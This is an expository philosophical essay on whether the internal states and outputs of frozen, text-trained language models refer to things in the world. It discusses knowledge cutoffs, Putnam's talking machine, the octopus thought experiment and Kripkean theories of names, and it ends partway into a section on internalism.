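# Reference and world-tracking in language models that are trained once and have no perception

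## Frozen models and the question of what their states are about

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it produces an answer, an essay or working code. Developers train the model on an enormous body of human writing that stops at some date, then freeze its parameters and release it. For a year or more afterwards, people ask it questions about a changing world it has never perceived, such as who runs a ministry, which drug guideline applies or whether a bridge has reopened.

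Philosophers have long asked how a word or a thought can be about a particular thing, and most of their answers start from creatures that perceive and act on what they think about. Those answers are hard to apply to a model trained only on text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the worry that such a model is stuck on "a carousel of numbers", with no connection to the things the numbers are supposed to represent. One question is whether anything inside the model stands for, say, a government minister, or whether only its readers make that connection. Another is what happens to any such connection when the minister resigns. A model that names last year's minister may simply be wrong about the minister, which is possible only if something in the model is about the minister. People often confuse the two questions because this kind of error makes the model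 seem to have lost its connection to the world.

### Training, then freezing

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of them. In an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024), GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, software compares those probabilities with the token that followed in the document. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that govern the arithmetic, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating this procedure through trillions of tokens, without anyone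 telling the model what a token stands for. The largest version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

In post-training, which comes next, developers show the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of answers it has produced, and adjust the weights again so that highly rated answers become more likely. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, says this stage aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Ratings can reward an answer for being true, whereas pretraining rewards matching a document whether or not it is true, and this difference is relevant to some theories of content.

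After training, the weights do not change, so the model learns nothing lasting from its conversations. A developer can train a successor, possibly on data that includes what users typed, but the successor is a different set of weights with its own history.

Such a system could carry content in its weights, its activations or its context, which last for different lengths of time. The weights persist for as long as anyone runs the model. Activations are the vectors the model computes from a given input, and they last only for that computation. The context is the text the model receives for one task, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any pages that software has added. Activations depend on both weights and context. Millière and Buckner explain that older word-vector systems gave "bank" the same vector whether the text was about rivers or money. In a current model,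 a mechanism called self-attention lets the vector for one token take up information from others in the context, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

### The cutoff, and what search changes

Developers have to collect text before they can train on it, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. This date is approximate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for one of its 2026 models, defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists the training data cutoff separately. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's support article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff. Anthropic's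 *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* suggests an explanation for the difference, since it dates the material from the public internet to February 2025 but gives no date for other data, such as contractors' work and text generated in-house. A model may therefore have some information about the months after its reliable cutoff. Its coverage of the last months before the cutoff is probably thin too, because people continue to write about an event for years.

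Staleness is the mismatch between what the model stores and what has become true since. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which has a June 2026 training cutoff, on 1 September 2026 and lists its retirement as no sooner than 1 September 2027. By then, its newest training text will be at least fourteen months old. Anthropic gives the same cutoff for the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer release does not always reduce staleness.

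Developers get around staleness by giving models tools such as web search. The model writes a request, ordinary software runs the search, and the text of the results goes into the context, where it shapes the activations as any other text would. The weights don't change. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes web search as a tool that an organisation's administrator can disable without changing the model. Once the task is over, the retrieved page is gone, and the next user gets a model whose training data still ends in June 2026.

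This makes "what does the model represent?" a slightly unclear question. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what carries the content in a system that combines a language model with retrieval, memory and tools. It could be the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool calls over time. They leave this open, but suspect that different components may get their content in different ways.

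### Without perception

All the current Claude models accept images as well as text. "Without perception" here means that nothing in the world reaches the model in use unless a person or a program puts it into the context, whereas an open eye takes in whatever passes in front of it. This applies to uploaded photographs too, and the photographs in the training data are as old as the rest of that data.

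A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière bears on whether much richer input would settle the matter. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearer perceives and every movement the wearer makes. Millions of people have one from birth. Engineers then train a network on the recordings, much as others train language models on text, by giving it a few seconds of someone's recording and having it predict the next few. The network would come to link the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the swing of a leg, but it would still be working from recordings of other people's interactions with the world.

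Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings would carry far more information about the world's structure than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree. They conclude that neither image input nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about things. It is easier to accept that neither is sufficient. If a network has learned only to predict pixels, there is so far no reason to think that its states are about dogs rather than dog-shaped patterns of pixels. Showing that neither is necessary requires an explanation of how text could make a model's states be about things, which the thought experiment does not supply.

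By 2026 they could consider a more interesting case, robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, joint positions and actions together. Training preserves internal states that help the robot's actions succeed, and camera input has helped to select those states. By contrast, they hold that a language model added to a robot after training to translate commands gains no new power to refer just because another part of the machine moves.

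### Being about something and keeping up with it

The content of a sentence or an internal state is what it is about and how it presents that thing as being. For example, the line "08:15 York, platform 3" in a printed railway timetable refers to a particular daily train, and its content is that this train leaves from platform 3 at 8:15. Whether the line is true depends on both its content and what the train does.

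Suppose the railway now moves the train to 08:40. The printed line still refers to the same train, since otherwise it could not be wrong about that train. But it does not track the departure time. A state tracks a fact if a change in the fact would change the state. The electronic board above the platform does track the departure time when it is working properly.

Tracking without content is just as common. A steel rail lengthens in the heat, so its length tracks the temperature rather well, but it can't misrepresent the temperature. Philosophers call this sort of connection natural meaning. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* is smoke and fire. If smoke in a forest naturally means fire, then there is a fire, and the smoke can't be false. Colleen's spots mean in this sense that she has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently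 has measles" is different because anyone can say it whether or not she has measles.

A state can misrepresent only if it has content that doesn't fit its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The state in the person's brain has the content *cat*, but its target on that occasion is the paper. An out-of-date answer from a language model is an error of this general kind if the model's states have content. If they have none, the error exists only in the reader's interpretation.

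Whether something meets the definition of tracking depends on when the changes happen. If the railway had settled on 08:40 before the print run, the timetable would read 08:40, but later changes to the schedule leave it as it was. Similarly, different events before a frozen model's cutoff would have led people to write different text, which would have produced different weights, but nothing that happens afterwards alters them. That dependence on past events might be enough for the model's states to refer to things in the world, but it cannot keep those states up to date.

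The timetable's marks have meaning because railways and passengers use them in an agreed way. Philosophers call this derived meaning. Causal theories of content assume that a person can think about trains without any such convention. A model's printed sentences have derived meaning, since English speakers can read them. The dispute is over whether its internal states have content that does not depend on readers.

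### Five senses of "grounding"

Stevan Harnad raised that dispute about an earlier generation of AI in 1990, calling it the symbol grounding problem. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language with nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. "Grounding" has since come to mean almost anything that might connect symbols to something other than more symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses of the word.

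Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it stands for, such as the word "Paris" to the city, without relying on an outside interpreter. Sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own remedy, connects a concept to stored sights, sounds and movements. Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. Epistemic grounding connects an expression to information in a database or other store of knowledge, and a search-backed answer is "grounded" in this sense.

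Only referential grounding bears on whether a state is about anything. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, such as a stored image of a dog or a database entry, which needs its own connection to what it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that relations among words can't provide this connection alone, however large the web of words, because indefinitely many webs are internally coherent and something outside them has to pick out the one that belongs to our world. Their argument also applies to search. A retrieved page can give an answer better support, but it doesn't explain how the words on the page, or the vectors the model computes from them, come to be about the minister.

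### Three theories of what fixes content

According to the causal-historical theory of names, which goes back to Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan, a name refers to whatever stands at the start of the chain of uses through which it reached the speaker. The speaker need not be able to describe the bearer. Michael Devitt's *Reference*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), gives the examples of people who refer to Cicero while ignorant of him and to Einstein while holding false beliefs about him. Because the chain fixes the reference, a speaker is wrong when they say something untrue of the person at its start. Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words such as "gold", which refers to whatever shares the inner structure of the original samples. However, mistakes can enter a chain, and names sometimes move to new bearers. Devitt responds that a name is linked to its bearer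 repeatedly, as people keep meeting the bearer after the first naming.

Informational theories start from what a state reliably indicates. A photograph of one of two identical twins is of Judy rather than Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it; resemblance cannot decide between them. Fred Dretske developed the approach in 1981 using ideas from the mathematical theory of information. Roughly, a state's content is what it carries information about under suitable conditions, and the state is in error when it occurs without that thing present. It is hard to say which conditions are suitable. If a fox at dusk sets off the same state as a dog, we need a reason to say that the state means *dog* and is wrong, rather than that it means *dog or fox* and is right. Jerry Fodor popularized this as the disjunction problem, which has no commonly agreed solution according to the Stanford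 Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even when a dog does cause the state, it acts on a person's brain through intermediate causes, such as the image on the retina. For a text-trained model, the nearest cause of a "dog" state is the word "dog", and the animals are much further back in the causal chain.

Teleosemantics makes content depend on function. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because earlier glands were selected for doing so, and it keeps that function even if it stops working. Similarly, a state represents what selection or learning shaped it to indicate or help bring about, and it is in error when it occurs without that thing. Neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges misrepresent when they fire and there is no edge. The theory therefore explains error easily, but it relies heavily on the past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and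 producing an exact duplicate of a man. On classical versions of teleosemantics, the duplicate's states have no content because they have no history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point to Nicholas Shea's milder version, on which the duplicate would begin to acquire content once it learned from success and failure. This version makes it easier to attribute content to artificial systems, which never evolved. It also means that any content a frozen model's weights support must come from learning before release.

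The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) combines these ideas by requiring both an informational link to the world and a history of selection for carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet both conditions. People live among the things they write about, so their text carries information about those things, and post-training for accuracy preserves the internal states that help produce true answers.

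### Reading and changing activations

None of these theories lets researchers read content directly from a model's activations, but they can gather evidence about it with probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to recover some property from the activations. For example, researchers record the activations for many city names, fit a regression to the cities' GPS coordinates, and test it on cities they held back. A good fit on those cities shows that the activations carry information about location, but not that the model uses it. Landau and Keren add that no amount of correlation can settle whether a state represents *dog* or *dog or fox*. They also cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and outside properties grows with the size of the model, which gives a probe on a very large model more ways to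 succeed by accident.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations or weights and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. If the model uses a certain direction in its vectors as longitude, then moving a city's vector along that direction should change its answers about time zones. Such a result would be evidence that later parts of the model use the state as information about location, which is much closer to what Landau and Keren ask for. It would not show tracking, because tracking requires changes in the world to change the state, and here the researcher changes it directly.

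For any state of a frozen model, or any sentence it produces, we can ask what determines its content, what would make it wrong, and whether the state would change if the world did. These questions are easy to answer for the timetable. The conventions of railways and passengers determine what a line is about, the line is wrong if the train leaves at another time, and the ink would stay the same even if the railway cancelled every train to York. For a model, what determines the content depends on which theory one accepts. Whether the state would change depends on which state one means. The weights would stay the same, but the activations the model computes from a page published this morning could differ.

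## Putnam's talking machine with no sense organs

In *Brains in a vat*, the opening chapter of a 1981 book, Hilary Putnam asks whether a machine that only converses could refer to anything. He begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to form a line that anyone would recognise as a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anything. Putnam denies that the line represents Churchill, and he would deny it even if the track had spelled out Churchill's name. Passers-by can take the line as a picture of Churchill, but the resemblance alone doesn't make it about him.

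Putnam then turns to Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. He adapts this into what he calls the Turing Test for Reference. If nobody can distinguish the partner's talk from that of someone who uses words to refer to the usual things, we conclude that the partner refers to them too. He thinks this is an excellent test in practice, but that something could pass it without referring to anything. His example is a computer programmed only to play the Imitation Game, with no cameras, microphones or limbs. It can converse beautifully about the scenery of New England, but it couldn't recognise an apple, a cow or a steeple right in front of it.

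According to Putnam, the machine lacks two kinds of rule that connect a speaker's words to experience and action. Language entry rules lead from experience to words, as when someone sees an apple and says "I see an apple". Language exit rules lead from words to actions other than speaking, as when someone says "I am going to buy some apples" and sets off for the shop. In the machine, sentences lead only to more sentences. Putnam calls this "syntactic play" and thinks it sounds like talk about apples only because English speakers conventionally use those words to refer to apples.

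In the chapter, Putnam imagines connecting two of these machines to play the Imitation Game with each other. They would go on fooling each other forever, he writes, "even if the rest of the world disappeared". He sees no more reason to think that their talk of apples refers to apples than to think that the ant has drawn Churchill. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe the same worry about language models before arguing against it. The worry is that a model trained only on text has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges, so perhaps its sentences mean no more than figures that ants make in the sand.

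### What kind of contact the argument demands

Putnam himself points out that the comparison with the ant is weaker than it looks. The ant would have traced the same line if Churchill had never lived, but the programmers would presumably have written a different program in a world without apples or steeples. They have seen apples, so there is some causal connection between real apples and the machine. Putnam replies that this connection is too weak for reference. It is conceivable, though fantastically unlikely, that the same machine would have existed even if apples never had. He gives more weight to the machine's complete insensitivity to whether apples continue to exist, since its conversation would be the same if they all vanished tomorrow.

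With that concession included, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A term can refer to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links the two.
2. The machine has no entry or exit rules, so neither perception nor action connects its word "apple" to apples.
3. The only remaining connection runs through the programmers, who have perceived apples.
4. That connection is not appropriate, because the machine would talk in the same way if apples ceased to exist.
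5. Therefore the machine's word "apple" does not refer to apples.

The first premise restates Putnam's causal constraint, as presented in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*. Almost anyone with a causal theory of reference could accept it, because the word "appropriate" is so vague. The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which specifies which connections are not good enough.

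The requirement must be for more than some contact with apples, however remote, because Putnam has granted that the machine has that. The chapter takes its title from a case with no contact at all. Putnam imagines brains that have always floated in a vat, receiving their experiences from automatic machinery that came into existence by chance. These brains have something like entry rules, since an experience as of a tree leads them to "say" that there is a tree. But no tree has ever helped to cause such an experience, and Putnam concludes that the brains can't refer to trees. The talking machine has no experiences, but real apples are part of its history.

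Putnam's reason for denying that the machine refers would still apply even if the machine had past contact with apples of its own, rather than only its programmers' contact. Suppose engineers had fitted the machine with cameras, let it learn among apples for a year, and then removed the cameras. It would then be just as insensitive to what happens to apples as the original machine. If that insensitivity rules out reference for the original machine, it also rules it out for this one, despite the year among apples.

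So the argument, as Putnam gives it, demands present contact, which seems too strict. A sailor three months into a submarine patrol talks about his house in the same way whether or not it burned down last week. If it did, "my house has a red door" is no longer true, but he is still talking about that house. Putnam can hardly require that the referent still be around, because in a note to the chapter he uses "exist" to cover the past and future as well as the present, so that we can refer to Churchill after his death.

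Putnam could reply that the sailor will eventually go home, see the ashes and stop talking about the door, whereas the machine has no way to find out. On this reading, a speaker can refer to a thing only while it could still lead the speaker to correct what they say about it. But suppose an accident on board permanently destroys the sailor's sight, hearing and touch. I find it hard to believe that his thoughts would stop being about his house at that moment.

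He can no longer track it, because he has no way of learning what happens to it. The disappearing-world test also tests tracking, and two sailors in a sealed cabin would fail it just as the two machines would.

The sailor once lived in the house, but the machine never had any such contact. Putnam's earlier work suggests that other people's contact can stand in for one's own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, cite it for the standard view that people refer to Shakespeare through a community of speakers, and Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers thinkers without senses who refer in this way. The ant and the machine show that producing the right marks isn't enough for reference, but they don't settle how direct the causal link has to be. Kirk Ludwig also thinks that Putnam's argument about the brains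 in a vat fails, but he disagrees with most critics, who think it fails in the step from the theory of reference to its conclusion.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) replaces the programmed machine with a learner. As Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story, two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and uses those patterns to answer both castaways. The castaways read its messages as being about coconuts and trees, but intuitively the messages have no meaning apart from that reading.

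Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail to give an appropriate answer when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this prediction out of their version, pointing out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Putnam's argument never depended on such a failure, since he stipulates that his machine passes the conversational test. Better models are therefore evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction but not against Putnam's argument.

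The octopus also differs from Putnam's machine in that it keeps receiving information about the islands. If a storm flattens the palm trees while the octopus is listening, the castaways will telegraph different things, and it will learn different patterns. Even after it cuts the cable, both castaways keep sending it news. If the islands disappeared, the messages would stop. The octopus is therefore indirectly sensitive to whether there are still coconuts, so anyone who denies that its messages refer to coconuts needs a different reason from Putnam's.

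Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intent, which is roughly what a speaker is trying to get across. They argue that nobody could work out that intent from the expressions alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière set this argument aside because they are asking about reference, which they consider more basic than understanding or communication. A frozen language model learns much as the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment does, from messages that people sent one another. After release, though, it is closer to Putnam's machine, because new information no longer changes its weights.

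### Recordings of everything people perceive

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearers perceive and do. They introduced it to counter the intuition, produced by the octopus story, that the trouble with the octopus is that it gets only telegraph signals. Given a snippet of someone's life, a network trained on these recordings, which they call an S-model, could continue it indefinitely, and nobody could tell the result from a real recording. They suggest that its speech might be considerably more coherent than a text model's.

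The recordings would contain many examples of people following Putnam's rules. The wearer would see an apple and say "I see an apple", or announce a trip to the shop and then walk there. The S-model would learn these regularities in great detail, but it would have no eyes or legs of its own with which to apply them. If two S-models were connected so that each continued the other's stream, the models would go on generating orchards after the last real orchard had gone. A model trained on complete recordings of human sensory life would therefore do no better on the disappearing-world test than one trained on text.

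The analogy between recordings and text is imperfect. If a wearer mistakes a wax apple for a real one, the recording still preserves how the light fell on the wax, whereas the wearer just writes "apple" in their diary. What a text contains depends on what its writer noticed, believed and bothered to write down. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that one might argue that images give more direct access than language to some properties, such as shape. This could give the S-model much better information about the past, but it wouldn't connect it to anything in the present.

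A more serious difficulty is that someone who is sure that a text model refers to nothing can accept the comparison and conclude that the S-model refers to nothing either. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, would presumably say this, since he takes grounding to be something organisms achieve through a "concern-laden encounter with the world", which no quantity of recordings gives a network. The sensorigraph makes it hard to blame a text model's supposed failure to refer on the poverty of text, but the argument that the model does refer has to come from a theory of content, such as the one Coelho Mollo and Millière defend.

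### Programmed to imitate, or shaped by what people wrote

Putnam's programmers set out to make a machine that could pass for a person. Pretraining is also a kind of imitation, since it rewards the model for matching documents. The important difference is how facts about the world get into the system. Most of the people who wrote the training data were doing things like reporting a fire, reviewing a hotel or complaining about the trains, rather than trying to help a machine pass for a person. Much of what they wrote depended on what had happened.

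Suppose lightning destroys a well-known New England steeple some years before a model's cutoff. Newspapers report it, and guidebooks change their descriptions. A model trained on this text may say that the church lost its steeple. If the lightning had missed, people would have written different things, and training would have produced different weights. No one at the company that trained the model needs to have heard of the church. Putnam's machine could say the same thing only if a programmer had learned about the steeple and written the program accordingly. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that text "bears the world's imprint", but they call a model's complete dependence on human mediation a substantial difference from the biological case.

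This weakens the third premise, that the machine's only link to apples runs through its programmers. It also removes some support for the fourth, because a link that carries so much detail about particular things is harder to dismiss as too weak. But it doesn't refute the fourth premise. A steeple that only a few people wrote about may leave no usable trace in the weights, and someone could hold that no amount of second-hand detail is enough.

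Putnam also called the link weak because the same machine could have existed without any apples. A later version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper discusses a similar case, Swamp LLM, in which an untrained model receives random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one has states that are about the world. The duplicate is like the ant, though even brief further training could begin to give its states world-involving functions. On this view, Putnam is right that an identical machine could have existed without apples and would not refer to them, but it doesn't follow that a machine with apples in its history also fails to refer. Someone who thinks that reference depends only on how a system is now built would have to reject this answer, but they would also have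 to reject most causal theories, including Putnam's own.

None of this makes a frozen model sensitive to later changes. If the lightning strikes a month after the cutoff, the weights stay the same, and the model, asked about the church without any tools, will still describe the steeple as standing. Putnam was right that such a machine would go on talking in the same way. But if the model's word for the steeple refers to it, as the sailor's words refer to his burned house, then what the model says is false. A web search could put a report of the fire into the model's context, though whether such tools amount to entry and exit rules is a separate question.

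## The name "Peano" in a model that has only read

The causal-historical theory of names offers the most direct argument that a frozen model's word for a burnt steeple refers to the steeple. Saul Kripke developed the theory to explain how people talk about things they have never encountered. Because a language model has never encountered anything, much of the philosophical debate about reference in these models is about whether his account of human speakers also applies to them.

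### Naming, and passing a name on

Kripke was arguing against a view he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a speaker associates each name with a description and the name refers to whatever fits that description. He pointed out that many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name, although Richard Dedekind had found them earlier. If the description settled the reference, those people would be talking about Dedekind when they say "Peano". In fact they are talking about Peano and are mistaken about him.

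In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke suggested that a name's history determines what it refers to instead. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides this account into two parts. In reference-fixing, someone gives a thing a name, either by pointing to it ("let's call this baby Richard") or by stipulating that the name will apply to whatever meets a description. In transmission, other people pick the name up and pass it on. Someone who overhears talk of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can then refer to Feynman, even if they couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist.

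Kripke thought that a name's reference passes from one speaker to another only if the person learning the name intends to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so when they call the aardvark "Napoleon" they aren't referring to the emperor. Kripke offered his account as a sketch rather than a finished theory, and he didn't spell out what the intention involves. This hardly matters for people, since almost everyone who learns a name has the intention without trying, but it has become the main point of dispute about language models.

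### Luke and the one-sentence article

Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the theory to the example of a student called Luke. He first hears of Peano when he reads an article consisting of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. His message is a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet Luke has no experience of Peano, and his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel.

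Luke can refer to Peano without knowing even what people in Peano's day called him. Mandelkern and Linzen make this point with an example adapted from Kripke, in which Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries called both of them "Georg Kreisel" and later generations gave them the names we use. Luke would still refer to Peano in that case.

Suppose developers train a model on the same article and it produces the same false sentence. Luke barely knows anything about Peano, but he differs from ants that happen to trace the sentence in sand because he got the name from people whose use of it leads back to the man. The model's training text came from such people too, so the model doesn't belong with the ants merely because it doesn't know Peano. A common objection is that a model receives only the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms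 have a history of use, which can determine reference whether or not the model has access to it.

They conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the way the theory requires, rather than on whether it has tasted apples or met mathematicians. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer, and they leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. To make membership seem less far-fetched, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with other people is through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse on it, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

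The example of Izzy shows that someone isolated from everything except text can still refer to things. But Izzy is human, and anyone who imagines him will assume that he has the usual human intentions. A sceptic can therefore accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that a model's words do.

### Whether training can replace an intention

Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention must be slight. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, because then Luke would be referring to Gödel. He also doesn't need to think about speech communities, since small children use names successfully without doing so. At most he needs some implicit intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even that intention.

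Koch tries to do without this intention, assuming for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states at all. He thinks speakers don't need it every time they use a name, because people mostly say names automatically. On his view, once a name has entered someone's vocabulary, it keeps referring to the same thing unless the person forms a conflicting intention, such as a plan to use it for an aardvark. A system with no intentions meets this condition because it can't form a conflicting one.

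Learning a name is different, and Koch accepts that something must then ensure continuity between the learner's use of it and other people's. An intention ensures this in people, and Koch argues that pretraining ensures it in a model by adjusting the weights until the model uses words as the training texts do. Kripke introduced the intention to rule out cases like the aardvark, but developers can instead build a system in which such cases don't arise. Koch thinks the same reasoning covers words such as "water", "tiger" and "money", which people introduce through samples or typical cases and then pass on much as they pass on names.

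This is a good answer to the complaint, which Koch quotes from the philosopher Fintan Mallory, that no intentional repetition secures the chain between a chatbot's output and its training data. But it overstates what pretraining achieves. The training data presumably include some posts about pets called Napoleon, and the model learns to continue those too. Pretraining rewards a model for following whichever use the surrounding text calls for, so stray uses are uncommon in a discussion of Waterloo but still possible. Human learning doesn't rule out mix-ups either, so the theory can hardly require a machine to rule them out.

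It is harder to say whether continuing a pattern of words amounts to continuing to use a name. Someone could copy Cyrillic text perfectly without knowing that it is made of letters, and we might hesitate to say that this person had learned any names. Koch could answer that the copied words still refer even if the copier doesn't, since he set out to defend only the claim that the words refer.

### Water and oxygen

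In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that Kripke's account, as Kripke stated it, seems to exclude language models. Kripke took care not to describe the transmission of reference in purely causal terms. My use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person I learned the name from used it to refer to him and I intend to refer to the same man. Without that intention, my use of the name is still causally connected to that person's use, but the connection doesn't transmit reference.

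Someone might then drop the intention and say that a word's history is enough by itself. Ostertag calls this naive externalism, and acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse it. His argument against it starts from the premise that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite something that made the difference. A word's history meets this requirement in Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different compound, XYZ, fills its rivers. Our word "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ because people on Earth acquired and used the word around H2O, and there was no XYZ here.

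But the history of the word's use can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen, because oxygen was present whenever anyone used the word in the presence of water. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists would help, since they distinguish pure samples of the two. But chemists vary their use of the word. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will usually accept ordinary water, but in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes the same request means something stricter. To defer to the right uses, a speaker would need the kind of discrimination that naive externalism was supposed to make unnecessary.

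The argument refutes the claim that history alone fixes reference. It is weaker against the claim that a model can inherit reference, because the problem about oxygen arises when people first name the substance. Whoever pointed at a river and named what was in it must somehow have been naming the liquid rather than the oxygen in it, and their interests and expectations presumably settled this. A child who learns "water" today can inherit that result without having to rule out oxygen again, so perhaps a model can too.

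Ostertag would say that the child inherits it by intending to conform, which brings the dispute back to intentions. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds. Koch's proposal is directly relevant to the second condition, because on his view training plays the role that deference plays in people.

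### The missing intention to defer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a broader conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence comes from ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would judge that what she said is false. If they are right, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it otherwise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to indefinitely many possible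 languages, so something about its producer has to determine which language's conventions apply.

The intentions can be implicit. In their version of the Luke case, a student called Lucy reads about Peano on an unreliable webpage. She counts as deferring to the page's author just because reading the page gave her a concept of Peano that explains her later uses of the name. If she then named her pet aardvark "Peano", a second concept would have to explain her uses of the name for the aardvark.

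Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models have nothing comparable. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens. A model's architecture could equally process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as language. The model also encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket. Millions of men are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. They suggest that if most of the training text about Muhammads were about a famous boxer, the model might refer to the boxer when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

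The two uses of "bat" share a vector only where text enters the model. Later layers separate them, as they do the uses of "bank". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, which found that the vectors for an ambiguous word in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, form separate clusters for its different senses. Mandelkern and Linzen also suggest a test that uses only a model's output probabilities. If "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" refers to the bird, the model should give other birds a higher probability in that position than it otherwise would. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that a model can likewise distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee accepts that models inherit reference through text, but thinks that a bare causal chain doesn't explain how a model selects the right Paris in context.

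Separate clusters are not intentions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a modest standard for Lucy. She needs only a concept that she acquired from the page and that explains her use of the name. A model would come close to meeting this standard if it had an internal state that formed through training on text about Peano, differed from its state for Gödel, and caused it to produce "Peano" in the right places. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that such a state is a concept, because it might record only which words go together. Researchers would have to examine particular states to find out, and they can't settle the question in advance from how a model divides text into tokens.

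If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's output has no meaning, an outdated answer is never false. They say that readers give the output an "ersatz" meaning by treating it as though a competent speaker had written it. This is often useful, because the interpretation a reader chooses may be true. When the interpretation is false, the reader acquires a false belief from meaningless text.

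### The internalist rejoinder

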